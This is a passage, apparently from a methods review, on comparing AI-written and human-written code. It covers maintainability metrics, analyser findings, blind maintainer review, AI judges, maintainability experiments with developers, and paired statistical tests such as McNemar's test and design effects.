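Code quality has no test as clear as an exploit test, which either obtains the secret file or fails. Most studies therefore use indirect measures calculated from the source code, which take little effort to produce and are repeatable. Some ask reviewers to judge the code, and very few measure how long it takes to change the code later.

### Length, complexity and the maintainability index

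The simplest measures are the number of lines of code (L), usually without blank lines and comments, and cyclomatic complexity (C), the count of branches and loops plus one. Halstead's measures treat a program as a string of operators (keywords, symbols and punctuation) and operands (names and fixed values). If a function contains N₁ operators and N₂ operands, with n₁ different operators and n₂ different operands, its volume and difficulty are:

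V = (N₁ + N₂) × log₂(n₁ + n₂)

D = (n₁ / 2) × (N₂ / n₂)

Difficulty grows when a function uses many kinds of operator or repeats the same names often. Volume times difficulty (V × D) is an estimate of mental effort.

The maintainability index combines three of these measures into a score from 0 to 100, and a higher score is supposed to mean that the code is easier to maintain. Improta and colleagues used Microsoft's version:

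MI = max(0, 100 × (171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 C − 16.2 ln L) / 171)

Every measure enters with a minus sign, so the index rises whenever code gets shorter. Halving the lines adds 6.6 points and halving the volume adds 2.1, whereas removing a branch adds only 0.13. The effect is visible in two of the bodies for `read_upload`, counted together with the line that holds the signature:

| | Lines | Cyclomatic complexity | Halstead volume | Maintainability index |
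|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (leaks files) | 2 | 1 | 98 | 79 |
| C (resists all four attacks) | 6 | 2 | 255 | 66 |

The function that leaks the secret file scores 13 points higher because it lacks the lines that would protect the file. A short function can be better than a long one that does the same job, but the formula doesn't take into account what the code does.

The Naples results show the same effect on a large scale. The model columns give the mean of the three models:

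| | Python: human | Python: models | Java: human | Java: models | C: human | C: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines | 12.8 | 6.6 | 14.1 | 7.8 | 26.4 | 11.4 |
| Halstead volume | 611 | 274 | 602 | 297 | 1,030 | 400 |
| Maintainability index | 60.6 | 68.5 | 59.8 | 66.7 | 52.1 | 62.2 |

The AI functions are about half as long as the human ones and score 6.9 to 10.2 points higher on the maintainability index. Halving both length and Halstead volume adds 8.7 points, so their shortness accounts for nearly all of the difference. Improta and colleagues also attribute the higher scores to compactness and do not treat them as a sign of better engineering. The difference may be smaller for newer models such as Claude Opus 4.8, whose functions were closer to human length.

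Length also explains most of the link between complexity and findings. Among the human Java functions, the rank correlation between the index and the number of findings was −0.51, so functions with a better index tended to have fewer findings. When Improta and colleagues controlled for length, the correlation shrank to −0.01. For cyclomatic complexity, it fell from 0.49 to 0.13. A study can therefore drop the index and report length, complexity and findings separately without losing much information.

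Improta and colleagues also measured how predictable each author's code is. They trained a simple statistical model on part of an author's functions and calculated the average surprise per token, in bits, on the rest. With names and fixed values masked, human Python code had about 0.95 bits per token and the models' code 0.75 to 0.82. Human code was also the least predictable in Java and C. Among DeepSeek-Coder's Python functions, the more predictable ones had more findings from the analyser, because they often followed a template that it flags.

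### Sorting findings by the repair they need

Improta and colleagues used a different analyser for each language: Pylint for Python, PMD for Java and Clang-Tidy for C. These tools have no common list of rules. To compare their findings, the researchers used Orthogonal Defect Classification (ODC), which IBM researchers developed in the early 1990s. ODC sorts defects by the kind of change that would repair them. It has eight defect types, but two of them, documentation and build defects, do not apply to single functions. Improta and colleagues also excluded rules about style and security, and assigned the remaining rules to six types:

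| Defect type | What the repair changes | Python rules | Java rules | C rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment | How a value is set | 46 | 13 | 38 |
| Algorithm | The computation or the order of steps | 118 | 88 | 48 |
| Interface | How the function works with its callers or libraries | 113 | 12 | 61 |
| Checking | Validation and error handling | 23 | 26 | 33 |
| Timing/Serialization | The order of events that share resources | 1 | 11 | 19 |
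| Function/Class/Object | The structure of a function or class | 49 | 76 | 59 |
| Total | | 350 | 226 | 258 |

One researcher assigned the rules, two others reviewed the list, and the group discussed disagreements until it reached a consensus. The researchers do not report how often they disagreed, and at least one assignment looks inconsistent, since an unused parameter counts as an Assignment defect in Python but as a Function/Class/Object defect in C. Pylint has 113 rules for Interface defects and PMD has 12, so a high share of these defects in Python may only reflect the number of rules. The six types are therefore safer for comparing authors within one language than for comparing languages.

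Within each language, the defect profiles differ clearly. In Java, 48% of the findings in human code are Algorithm defects, many of them warnings about overly complex methods. Longer methods trigger such warnings more easily. DeepSeek-Coder's Java code has more Checking and Function/Class/Object defects, such as leftover debugging output and fields that could be constants.

### One rule and 202,259 findings

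The ranking of authors by total findings changes from language to language:

| Findings | Human | OpenAI model | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 429,247 | 185,110 | 319,643 | 574,916 |
| Python without `protected-access` | 226,988 | about 178,000 | at least 306,000 | about 469,000 |
| Java | 202,129 | 161,056 | 242,437 | 123,180 |
| C | 224,585 | 190,828 | 277,955 | 239,334 |

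Qwen2.5-Coder has the most findings in Python and the fewest in Java, so whether AI code has more defects depends on the model and the language.

The second row leaves out one Pylint rule, `protected-access`, which produced 202,259 of the human Python findings (47%). The rule warns when code outside a class uses a name that begins with an underscore, which by Python convention is for use inside the class. Improta and colleagues note that experienced developers often break this convention on purpose. They remove the rule's findings from the human total and call the remainder comparable to the OpenAI model's total. A fair comparison removes these findings from every column, as the table does with rounded counts. This moves the human code from third place to second, ahead of DeepSeek-Coder.

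Many of these warnings probably come from the way the study extracted the functions. A method may use `self._cache` inside its class, but once it is cut out of the class, Pylint no longer recognizes `self` as an instance of that class. The models' results fit this explanation. GPT-3.5 received no signatures, so its functions rarely had a `self`, and it had about 7,000 such warnings. Qwen2.5-Coder, which received the signatures, had about 106,000. DeepSeek-Coder also received them but had few warnings, perhaps because it often wrote a class around its function.

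The choice of denominator matters as much as the choice of rules. Based on average lengths, the human Python code has about 118 findings per 1,000 lines and the OpenAI model's code about 95. Without `protected-access`, the figures are about 62 and 92, and the human code then has more findings per function but fewer per line. The results should include both measures, because findings per function show how much there is to repair in one delivered function and findings per line show how densely the problems occur.

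Java has a similar problem. PMD reads only complete classes, so Improta and colleagues wrapped every function in a minimal dummy class and switched off 12 rules that would have flagged the wrapper. The wrapper doesn't restore the original class's fields, so rules about fields can rarely apply to a human method, but they do apply when a model writes its own class. DeepSeek-Coder's most frequent Java finding, with 41,669 cases, is a field that never changes and could be a constant, though in a complete class another method might change it. About 16,000 more findings are for unused private fields. Without these two rules, DeepSeek-Coder's total would fall to about 185,000, close to the human total.

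The extra classes are still a fault if the specification asked for a single function, but one failure to follow the specification should not count as several quality findings. To avoid these artefacts, researchers can paste each human and AI function into the original file, analyse the whole file and count only the findings inside the function. This works for human code from known repositories, but an AI function that uses different names may not fit.

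### Puzzles, student projects and SonarQube

Other matched studies use smaller sets of programs. Jamil and colleagues tried several prompts on the HumanEval exercises. They measured the code with standard analysers and combined the measures with TOPSIS, a method that ranks options by how close they come to the best value on every measure. *Can LLMs Produce Better Object-Oriented Designs than Human-Involved Development?* (Zhang, Wen and Tempero, 2026) reports that the AI code in this study did not consistently beat the human code, but GPT-4 with enhanced prompts did best on several measures. A TOPSIS ranking depends on how much weight the researcher gives each measure.

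Molison and colleagues used SonarQube, an analyser that also estimates how many minutes an issue would take to fix, but they did not time actual repairs. On introductory puzzles, the estimate was 7.2 minutes per issue for human solutions and 3.75 for GPT-4o without examples. On competition puzzles, the gap shrank to 6.95 against 6.14. SonarQube rated an issue in one human solution as critical because the program loaded everything from a library it never used, which is untidy but harmless in a contest. Nearly half of the GPT-4o programs tested in this condition had failed, so some of the code with lower repair estimates did not work.

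A program can also get a good SonarQube rating without working correctly. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code*, Szych and Schwerk (2026) had three models each make three attempts at a program that builds a family tree of species from DNA. SonarQube gave all nine programs an A, its best rating, for security, reliability and maintainability. Only two of the nine ran without manual corrections, and none passed more than five of the seven tests.

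Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping only programs that passed every test. The task, a postgraduate course assignment, was to write a Java version of Kalah, a board game in which players move seeds between pits. They collected 93 student projects from 2021, before AI assistants were common, and 57 from 2024. Three models received the same requirements and 19 tests, with up to five rounds of repair. The researchers ran each model 90 times with each of three prompts, which contained different amounts of design advice.

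They measured the designs partly by listing six concepts from the rules of the game (board, game, player, pit, house and store) and checking which had a class of their own. These results are for the prompt with the most design advice:

| | Students 2021 | Students 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 93 | 57 | 85 | 90 | 90 |
| Concepts with a class (median, of 6) | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
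| Projects with a class for the board | 82% | 81% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Projects with a class for houses | 78% | 63% | 19% | 12% | 0% |
| Share of lines in the largest class (median) | 31% | 40% | 41% | 52% | 43% |

The AI projects were smaller overall than the students' projects, but more of their code was in a single class. Projects by GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had fewer code smells (patterns that suggest a design problem, such as an overlong method) per 1,000 lines than the students', while those by Gemini 3.1 Pro had more. Gemini 3.1 Pro typically wrote the whole game as one class when given no design advice, and as four classes when given the most specific advice.

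Zhang and colleagues interpret the missing classes as oversimplification that makes a program harder to understand and change. But in a small game, a list of numbers may be enough to store the seeds, and a class for each house may only add code. Nobody tried to change the programs, so the study doesn't show which view is right. The 2024 students' designs were closer to the models' than the 2021 students' were, perhaps because the 2024 students used AI or because they were a different group.

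### Blind review with human patches as a control

Reviewers can judge qualities that analysers have no rules for, such as whether a change suits the project. Their verdicts also vary, so a comparison needs to measure that variation. METR did this in its blind review by including 47 human-written patches as a control. Maintainers accepted 68% of them, so a model with a raw acceptance rate of 34% gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

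With so few human patches, their true acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, so a raw 34% could be adjusted to anything from 42% to 62%. METR's error bars leave out this uncertainty. The review may also have favoured the human patches, because maintainers could have recognised ones their projects had merged years before. However, METR removed leftover debugging files from the AI patches and asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the AI patches.

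METR asked the maintainers for the main reason they rejected each patch, which distinguishes poor code quality from breaking other code or failing to solve the problem. GPT-5's patches had substantially more quality problems than those of the Anthropic models, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mainly in quality. The maintainers also estimated how close each patch was to being acceptable. The human patches averaged about 90%, although the maintainers rejected almost a third of them, so a graded score provides information that a yes-or-no verdict does not.

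METR assigned each patch to one maintainer, so its data do not show how often two reviewers would agree. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, provide some evidence from a related task, rating short descriptions of code. They rejected an older collection of ratings partly because its reviewers hardly agreed, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.2 (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement). Their own nine judges received written guidelines for every score and reached 0.56 to 0.81. The judges and descriptions also differed, so the guidelines may not explain all of the improvement.

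A researcher could adapt the questionnaire by Szych and Schwerk, which has 14 statements about structure, comments and ease of use. Reviewers rate their agreement with statements such as "It would be easy to modify functions defined in the code" on a five-point scale. Their study included no human-written programs, so it has no baseline like METR's.

Blinding reviewers is harder for quality than for security, because the comments and layout that reveal who wrote a program are part of what the reviewers should judge. A researcher can leave them in, ask reviewers to guess whether each program was written by an AI, and check whether the programs they guessed were AI-written received lower scores regardless of who wrote them.

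### AI models as judges

An AI judge can score thousands of programs for little money, so its errors matter. Crupi and colleagues had eight models judge whether 1,405 Java and 1,281 Python functions did what their descriptions required. People wrote some of the functions and the same models wrote the rest. The researchers compared the verdicts with test results, after discarding tasks whose tests an empty or dummy function could pass.

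GPT-4-turbo was the best judge overall. In Java it accepted 72% of the correct functions, but also 50% of the wrong ones. In Python it accepted only 46% of the correct functions and 35% of the wrong ones. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.21 for Java and 0.10 for Python, where 1 is perfect agreement. Results differed little across four prompts. Some of the errors came from judging the wrong property, such as rejecting correct code because it was slow.

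At the Java error rates, small measurement errors would greatly change the result of a comparison. The correction formula for analysers also applies here, with r = 72% and f = 50%. If the judge accepted 65% of the human functions and 60% of the AI functions, the corrected shares of correct functions would be 68% and 45%. The correction multiplies both the measured difference and any error in it by about 4.5. Current models probably judge better than GPT-4-turbo, which is now old, but researchers have to measure the error rates of these newer models again.

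Tests can show when an AI judge is wrong about correctness, but only human judgement can check its ratings of readability or design. Szych and Schwerk cite a study by R. Wang and colleagues that found AI judges could replace people in some software tasks, but the study compared the models with only two human raters. An AI judge may prefer the style of its own code, so a matched comparison needs human scores for a sample of both the AI-written and human-written programs, as it does when AI reviews security.

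### Asking new developers to change the code

The international standard ISO 25010 defines maintainability as how effectively and efficiently people can modify a product, so the most direct way to measure it is to have people modify the code. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) did this with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned each new participant one of the resulting programs to extend without AI.

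The new developers took about as long with either kind of program, and the quality of their code did not differ significantly. Borg and colleagues also measured quality with CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that falls with each code smell, developed by CodeScene, the company where Borg works. Code by people who regularly used AI seemed to lead to slightly better scores, but the effect was uncertain.

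The result makes a large loss of maintainability unlikely for tasks of this kind, but it does not prove that the two kinds of code are equally maintainable. In the first phase, participants with an assistant finished a median of 30.7% faster. That phase was observational, so differences between the participants could explain part of the gain. The experiment took place in late 2024, before coding agents became common, and every program had a human co-author, so the findings don't show how maintainable programs written by a model alone are.

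The same design would work for a matched comparison. The researcher takes human and AI programs that pass the same tests and chooses several change requests before looking at the code. The researcher then randomly assigns each developer a program they haven't seen, without saying whether a human or an AI wrote it. After the developers make the changes, the researcher runs hidden tests on the programs and records how long the developers took and how many finished. Many developers would now give such a request to an AI agent, so some should work with an agent and some without.

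The choice of change request matters because a program can be easy to change in one way and hard in another. In Kalah, changing the board's colour would be a poor test of the design. Adding a separate seed limit for each house would test whether having a house class, which most of the AI projects lacked, makes the change easier.

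## Analysing the paired results

Each row of the results table covers one task and gives the measurements for the human program and the AI program. The same table can support opposite conclusions, depending on what the researcher divides the results by and whether the analysis keeps the pairs together.

### Findings per function and per line

In the C part of the Naples study, Semgrep reported 58,061 security findings in 280,518 human-written functions and 48,222, or 17% fewer, in the same number of functions written by gpt-oss-20B. But the human functions average 26.41 lines and the model's 14.51, for totals of about 7.4 million and 4.1 million lines. Per thousand lines, the model's code had 51% more findings.

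| C functions | Human | gpt-oss-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Findings per 100 functions | 20.7 | 17.2 |
| Functions with at least one finding | 8.9% | 9.4% |
| Findings per 1,000 lines | 7.8 | 11.8 |
| Severe findings per 100 functions | 4.8 | 2.1 |
| Severe findings per 1,000 lines | 1.8 | 1.5 |

The figures per line are approximate because Improta and colleagues left unreadable functions out of the length measurements.

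In a matched comparison, the number of flaws per function is usually a better main figure than the number per line. Both writers had the same job, the user will install one program or the other, and each writer decided how long to make the code. If a programmer adds ten lines of harmless logging to a ten-line function with one flaw, the number of flaws per line halves, but an attacker can still exploit the same flaw.

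Findings per line are more useful when the two groups did different jobs, as in CodeRabbit's pull requests, because length then roughly indicates the size of the job. Counting findings per function can favour incomplete code, because a function that does half the job has fewer places for a flaw. Functional tests would expose such a function, but the Naples functions have no tests, so unfinished work may account for part of gpt-oss-20B's advantage.

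The severe findings are easier to interpret because the model has fewer of them both per function and per line, though its lead is smaller per line (20%) than per function (56%). A result that holds for both denominators is safer to report than one that holds for only one.

### Adjusting for length

In the Naples study, other measures of complexity lost most of their correlation with defects after adjustment for length, as the maintainability index did. In human Java code, length had a rank correlation of 0.55 with the number of defects. Nesting depth (how many branches and loops sit inside one another) and Halstead volume each had a correlation of 0.49, which fell to 0.15 and 0.05 respectively after adjustment. No measure had an adjusted correlation above 0.21 with security findings for any author in any language.

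Two stronger correlations remained. C functions with more parameters had more Interface defects (0.56 for human code), but the most common rule in that group applies only to functions with at least two parameters. In Python, DeepSeek-Coder's functions with a lower Halstead volume had more structural defects (−0.45) because the model often wrote small, unnecessary classes. A study should therefore not use low complexity as evidence of security. Egli and Balebako measure complexity partly because earlier research found that it predicts vulnerabilities, but the Naples data give that reasoning little support.

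Program length can also hide a difference between AI and human code. In the C++ comparison by Mahmud and colleagues, the analyser Cppcheck flagged AI and human programs at fairly similar rates. An increase of one standard deviation in length multiplied the odds of a warning (the chance of a warning divided by the chance of none) by about six. After adjustment for length, the AI programs had 32% lower odds of a warning than the human ones.

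A result adjusted for program length compares programs of equal length, but people and models may differ partly in how much code they write. If a model writes safer code only because it writes less of it, the adjustment removes a real advantage. The researcher should report both the adjusted and unadjusted results, with the unadjusted one first. The same caution applies to adjusting for the share of tests passed, or to looking only at programs that pass them all. Among those programs, Mahmud and colleagues found memory or arithmetic errors in 3.6% of the human ones and 1.8% of the AI ones, the reverse of the overall result. However, only 19% of the AI programs had passed every test, compared with 75% of the human programs.

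### A paired test on 200 tasks

Suppose a person and a model each write one program for each of 200 tasks, and an analyser checks them all. The totals below match the Python results on CQBench, where Claude Opus 4.8 had security findings on 28% of the tasks and the human references on 15.5%. Improta and colleagues published only the totals, so the number of tasks where both programs had findings is invented.

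| | Human program flagged | Human program clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI program flagged | 20 | 36 | 56 |
| AI program clean | 11 | 133 | 144 |
| Total | 31 | 169 | 200 |

On 153 tasks the two programs had the same result, so these tasks do not show which side does worse. The evidence comes from the 47 tasks on which they differed. If people and the model were equally likely to write flagged code, these tasks should split about evenly, like 47 coin tosses. They split 36 to 11. McNemar's test measures how unusual such a split is:

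(36 − 11)² / (36 + 11) = 25² / 47 = 13.3

If there were no real difference, a value above 3.84 would occur about 5% of the time, and one of 13.3 or more about 3 times in 10,000. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) also uses this test because it compares prompts on the same 164 exercises. It reports the odds ratio as well, which is the first count divided by the second. In this example, the odds ratio is 36/11, or 3.3.

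The test statistic depends on how often both programs were flagged on the same task, as well as on the totals. For Python, it would be 7.2 if the two programs were never flagged on the same task and 25 with the greatest possible overlap, so the gap is significant in either case. For Java, where the totals were 16% and 12.5%, it could be anywhere from 0.9 to 7.0, so the percentages alone are not enough to tell whether the gap is significant. Publishing all four counts solves this problem.

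When there are few disagreements, the choice of test version can decide whether the result is significant. For a 9 to 2 split, the formula above gives 4.45 and a p-value of 0.035. The p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if there is no real difference. The exact version, which treats each disagreement as a fair coin toss, gives 0.065, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The mid-p version subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value and gives 0.039. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared the versions and recommended the formula above or the mid-p version over the exact one, which too often misses real differences. *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles* switches to mid-p when there are fewer than 20 disagreements, which is a reasonable rule if the researcher adopts it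 before seeing the data.

### How many tasks a study needs

The number of tasks depends on the size of the gap and on how often the two sides disagree. Let g be the gap and d the share of tasks with different results. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% level, the study needs

n = (1.96 √d + 0.84 √(d − g²))² / g²

tasks. Medical researchers use the same formula to compare two tests on the same patients, as *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment* did for cancer patients in Nairobi. In the invented example, d is 47/200, or 23.5%. A gap of 12.5 points then requires about 116 tasks, and a gap of 3 points about 2,050.

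With 200 tasks and this rate of disagreement, a study can reliably detect gaps of about 9.5 points or more. The Java gap on CQBench was 3.5 points, which would take about 1,500 tasks to detect reliably. The "not significant" result is therefore weak evidence that Claude and the human programmers wrote equally secure Java code.

Less disagreement makes small gaps easier to detect. If the two sides differed on only 10% of the tasks, about 870 tasks would be enough to detect a 3-point gap. A pilot study can give a rough value for d. *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* shows how to do the calculation in G*Power, a free program that takes the odds ratio and the share of disagreements as inputs.

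*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a similar calculation for comparing two language models, in which 969 questions are needed to detect a 3-point gap. That example assumes that each score has no chance variation, but a single program per task is a noisier measurement.

### Repeated programs for the same task

Writing several programs for each task reduces this noise, but it cannot replace adding tasks. Egli and Balebako's 13 exercises with 60 attempts each came to 780 programs per model. These are not 780 independent pieces of evidence, because programs for the same exercise tend to succeed or fail together. Treating them as independent is called pseudoreplication, a problem that *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, discusses together with the standard correction, the design effect:

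1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of programs per task and ρ is the correlation between programs for the same task. With 60 programs and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 30.5, so the 780 programs carry as much information as 780/30.5, or about 26, independent ones. The table applies the same correlation to other designs:

| Tasks | Programs per task | Programs in total | Equivalent independent programs |
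|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1 | 13 | 13 |
| 13 | 10 | 130 | 24 |
| 13 | 60 | 780 | 26 |
| 78 | 10 | 780 | 142 |
| 260 | 3 | 780 | 390 |
| 780 | 1 | 780 | 780 |

With 13 tasks, even a million programs per task would give only as much information about other tasks like these as 26 independent programs. A researcher who cares only about these 13 tasks can estimate the model's success rate on them precisely from 780 programs.

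The correlation varies widely. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) estimated it for problems from the same source rather than for repeated attempts, and found about 0.74 among variants of one school mathematics question and about 0.035 among SWE-bench tasks from the same project. The typical error of a score on 100 mathematics problems was 2.7 points if they came from 100 different question templates and 9.2 points if they came from 10. With 10 templates, 95% intervals that ignored the grouping contained the true score only about half the time.

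Even a low correlation between tasks from the same project matters when there are many tasks per project. The 221,795 Java functions in the Naples study come from 4,296 projects, or about 52 per project, and Improta and colleagues treated the functions as independent. If Qiu's figure of 0.035 applied to them, the design effect would be about 2.8 and the intervals should be about 1.7 times as wide. The sample is so large that wider intervals would hardly change the study's conclusions, but the same adjustment could overturn a result based on 200 functions from four projects.

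Standard remedies also need enough groups. One is the cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole tasks or projects at random from the data and recalculates the result each time to measure how much it varies. *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups. In Qiu's SWE-bench tests, 95% intervals from this method contained the true score 53% of the time with two projects and never with one. Adding tasks is the better solution, but a researcher with 13 could use a Bayesian model that describes the grouping explicitly. In the simulations in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), only such a model produced intervals of the right width at every sample size.

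Extra AI programs cannot remove the noise from the human programs. Miller's formulas show this for 198 tasks, under simple assumptions about task difficulty. With one answer per task from each of two models, the smallest gap a study can reliably detect is 13.2 points, and with ten from each it is 7.5 points. Comparing ten AI programs per task with one human program gives 10.8 points, and comparing them with three human programs gives 8.5 points. A second or third programmer per task can therefore reduce the detectable gap more than dozens of extra AI programs.

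McNemar's test requires one AI-written and one human-written program per task. When a task has several of either, the simplest method is to calculate the share of flawed programs in each group, subtract one share from the other, and analyse the differences, using one value per task.

### Mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects model can handle designs that the simpler methods cannot, such as one in which 30 people each solve six of 60 tasks and the number of programs varies. For a yes-or-no result such as "has a flaw", it has this form:

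log-odds of a flaw = a + b × AI + t + s × AI + w

"AI" is 1 for an AI program and 0 for a human one. The average difference between AI and human programs is b, and e^b is the corresponding odds ratio. The term t is how risky the task is for people and AI alike, s is how far the gap between them on that task differs from the average, and w is how error-prone the individual writer is. The analysis estimates how widely t, s and w vary across tasks and writers. If the study includes only one AI model, the result applies to that model alone, because the analysis cannot separate effects specific to that model from those common to AI models in general.

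Mahmud and colleagues had up to nine AI programs and at most two human programs for each task. They used a related method, generalised estimating equations, which also accounts for the similarity of programs written for the same task. For errors that the sanitizers detected, the odds ratio was 2.15, with a 95% interval from 1.52 to 3.03. A mixed-effects model gave 2.25. To check whether the uneven numbers of programs mattered, they repeated the analysis 200 times, each time choosing two AI programs per task at random. The median odds ratio was 2.55, and the difference was significant every time.

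### Many measures

A study that compares 20 measures at the 5% level will probably find a difference even if there is none. If the measures are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. One common correction, Holm's method, compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of measures, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. Another common correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg method, instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the differences the study reports.

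If five measures have p-values of 0.0003, 0.012, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.3, four are significant at the 0.05 level without a correction. With Holm's method, only the first two remain significant, because 0.02 exceeds 0.05/3. With Benjamini–Hochberg, all four do, because the fourth p-value, 0.03, is below 0.05 × 4/5 = 0.04. Holm's method suits a study with a few claims that each have to be right, while Benjamini–Hochberg suits a broad search like the Naples study, which used it. The correction has to cover every comparison the researcher made. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, therefore tests all pairs of models together, including those a user might prefer to leave out.

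It also helps to name one main measure before the study, such as the share of tasks on which an exploit test succeeds. Researchers can then use the other measures to find questions for later studies.

### Effect sizes and intervals

A p-value depends on the sample size as well as on the difference. In the Naples study, every difference in length and complexity between authors was significant at p < 0.001, partly because the study had hundreds of thousands of pairs. The size of a difference and its confidence interval are more useful than its p-value.

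In the 200-task example, the AI programs were flagged 12.5 percentage points more often than the human programs, with a 95% interval from 6 to 19 points. If the researcher treated the programs as two separate groups, the interval would run from 4.5 to 20.5 points. An unpaired study would need about one and a half times as many tasks for the same precision. The advantage of pairing depends on how often the same tasks cause problems for both the AI and human programs.

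The odds ratio of 3.3 means that, among tasks where only one of the two programs was flagged, it was the AI program 3.3 times as often as the human one. Across all tasks, AI programs were flagged only 1.8 times as often as human ones (28% against 15.5%). The difference in percentage points is easier to understand and should be reported before the odds ratio.

The summary statistic also has to suit the data. Improta and colleagues report the median difference between paired functions, which works well for length. For security findings, the median difference would be zero, because neither function has a finding in more than 80% of the C pairs that compare human code with gpt-oss-20B's. The average difference or the share of flagged functions is more informative for security findings.

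To claim that two sides are about equal, a researcher should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, then check that the whole confidence interval falls within that margin. Sandoval and colleagues did this with a 10% margin. If Claude and the human references disagreed on 47 of the 200 Java tasks, the interval for the 3.5-point gap would run from about −3 to 10 points. That range would include both no difference and a difference that a company would care about.

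### A checklist for reporting or auditing a comparison

An auditor should start with the choice of tasks, because no later analysis can repair a biased one.

| Step | What the study should report | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | The population, the selection rule and every exclusion | Tasks on which one side had already failed |
| Specification | The full text that each side received | A docstring for the model, a whole project for the programmer |
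| Human programs | Who wrote them, when, and how many per task | A single programmer, or only top-ranked solutions |
| AI programs | Model version, dates, settings, tools and attempts | First drafts against revised human code |
| Function | Pass rates and programs lost at each step, for each side | Tests copied from the human program's behaviour |
| Security | Tools, rules and error rates, for each side | Unchecked warnings under the name "vulnerabilities" |
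| Quality | Length, complexity and findings as separate figures | One combined score |
| Denominator | Results per task and per line | Only the version with the larger gap |
| Pairs | All four counts, or the gap with its interval | Two percentages and nothing else |
| Sample size | The number of tasks, projects and writers | A large number of programs from a few tasks |
| Measures | Every measure tested, the main one and the correction | Only significant results |
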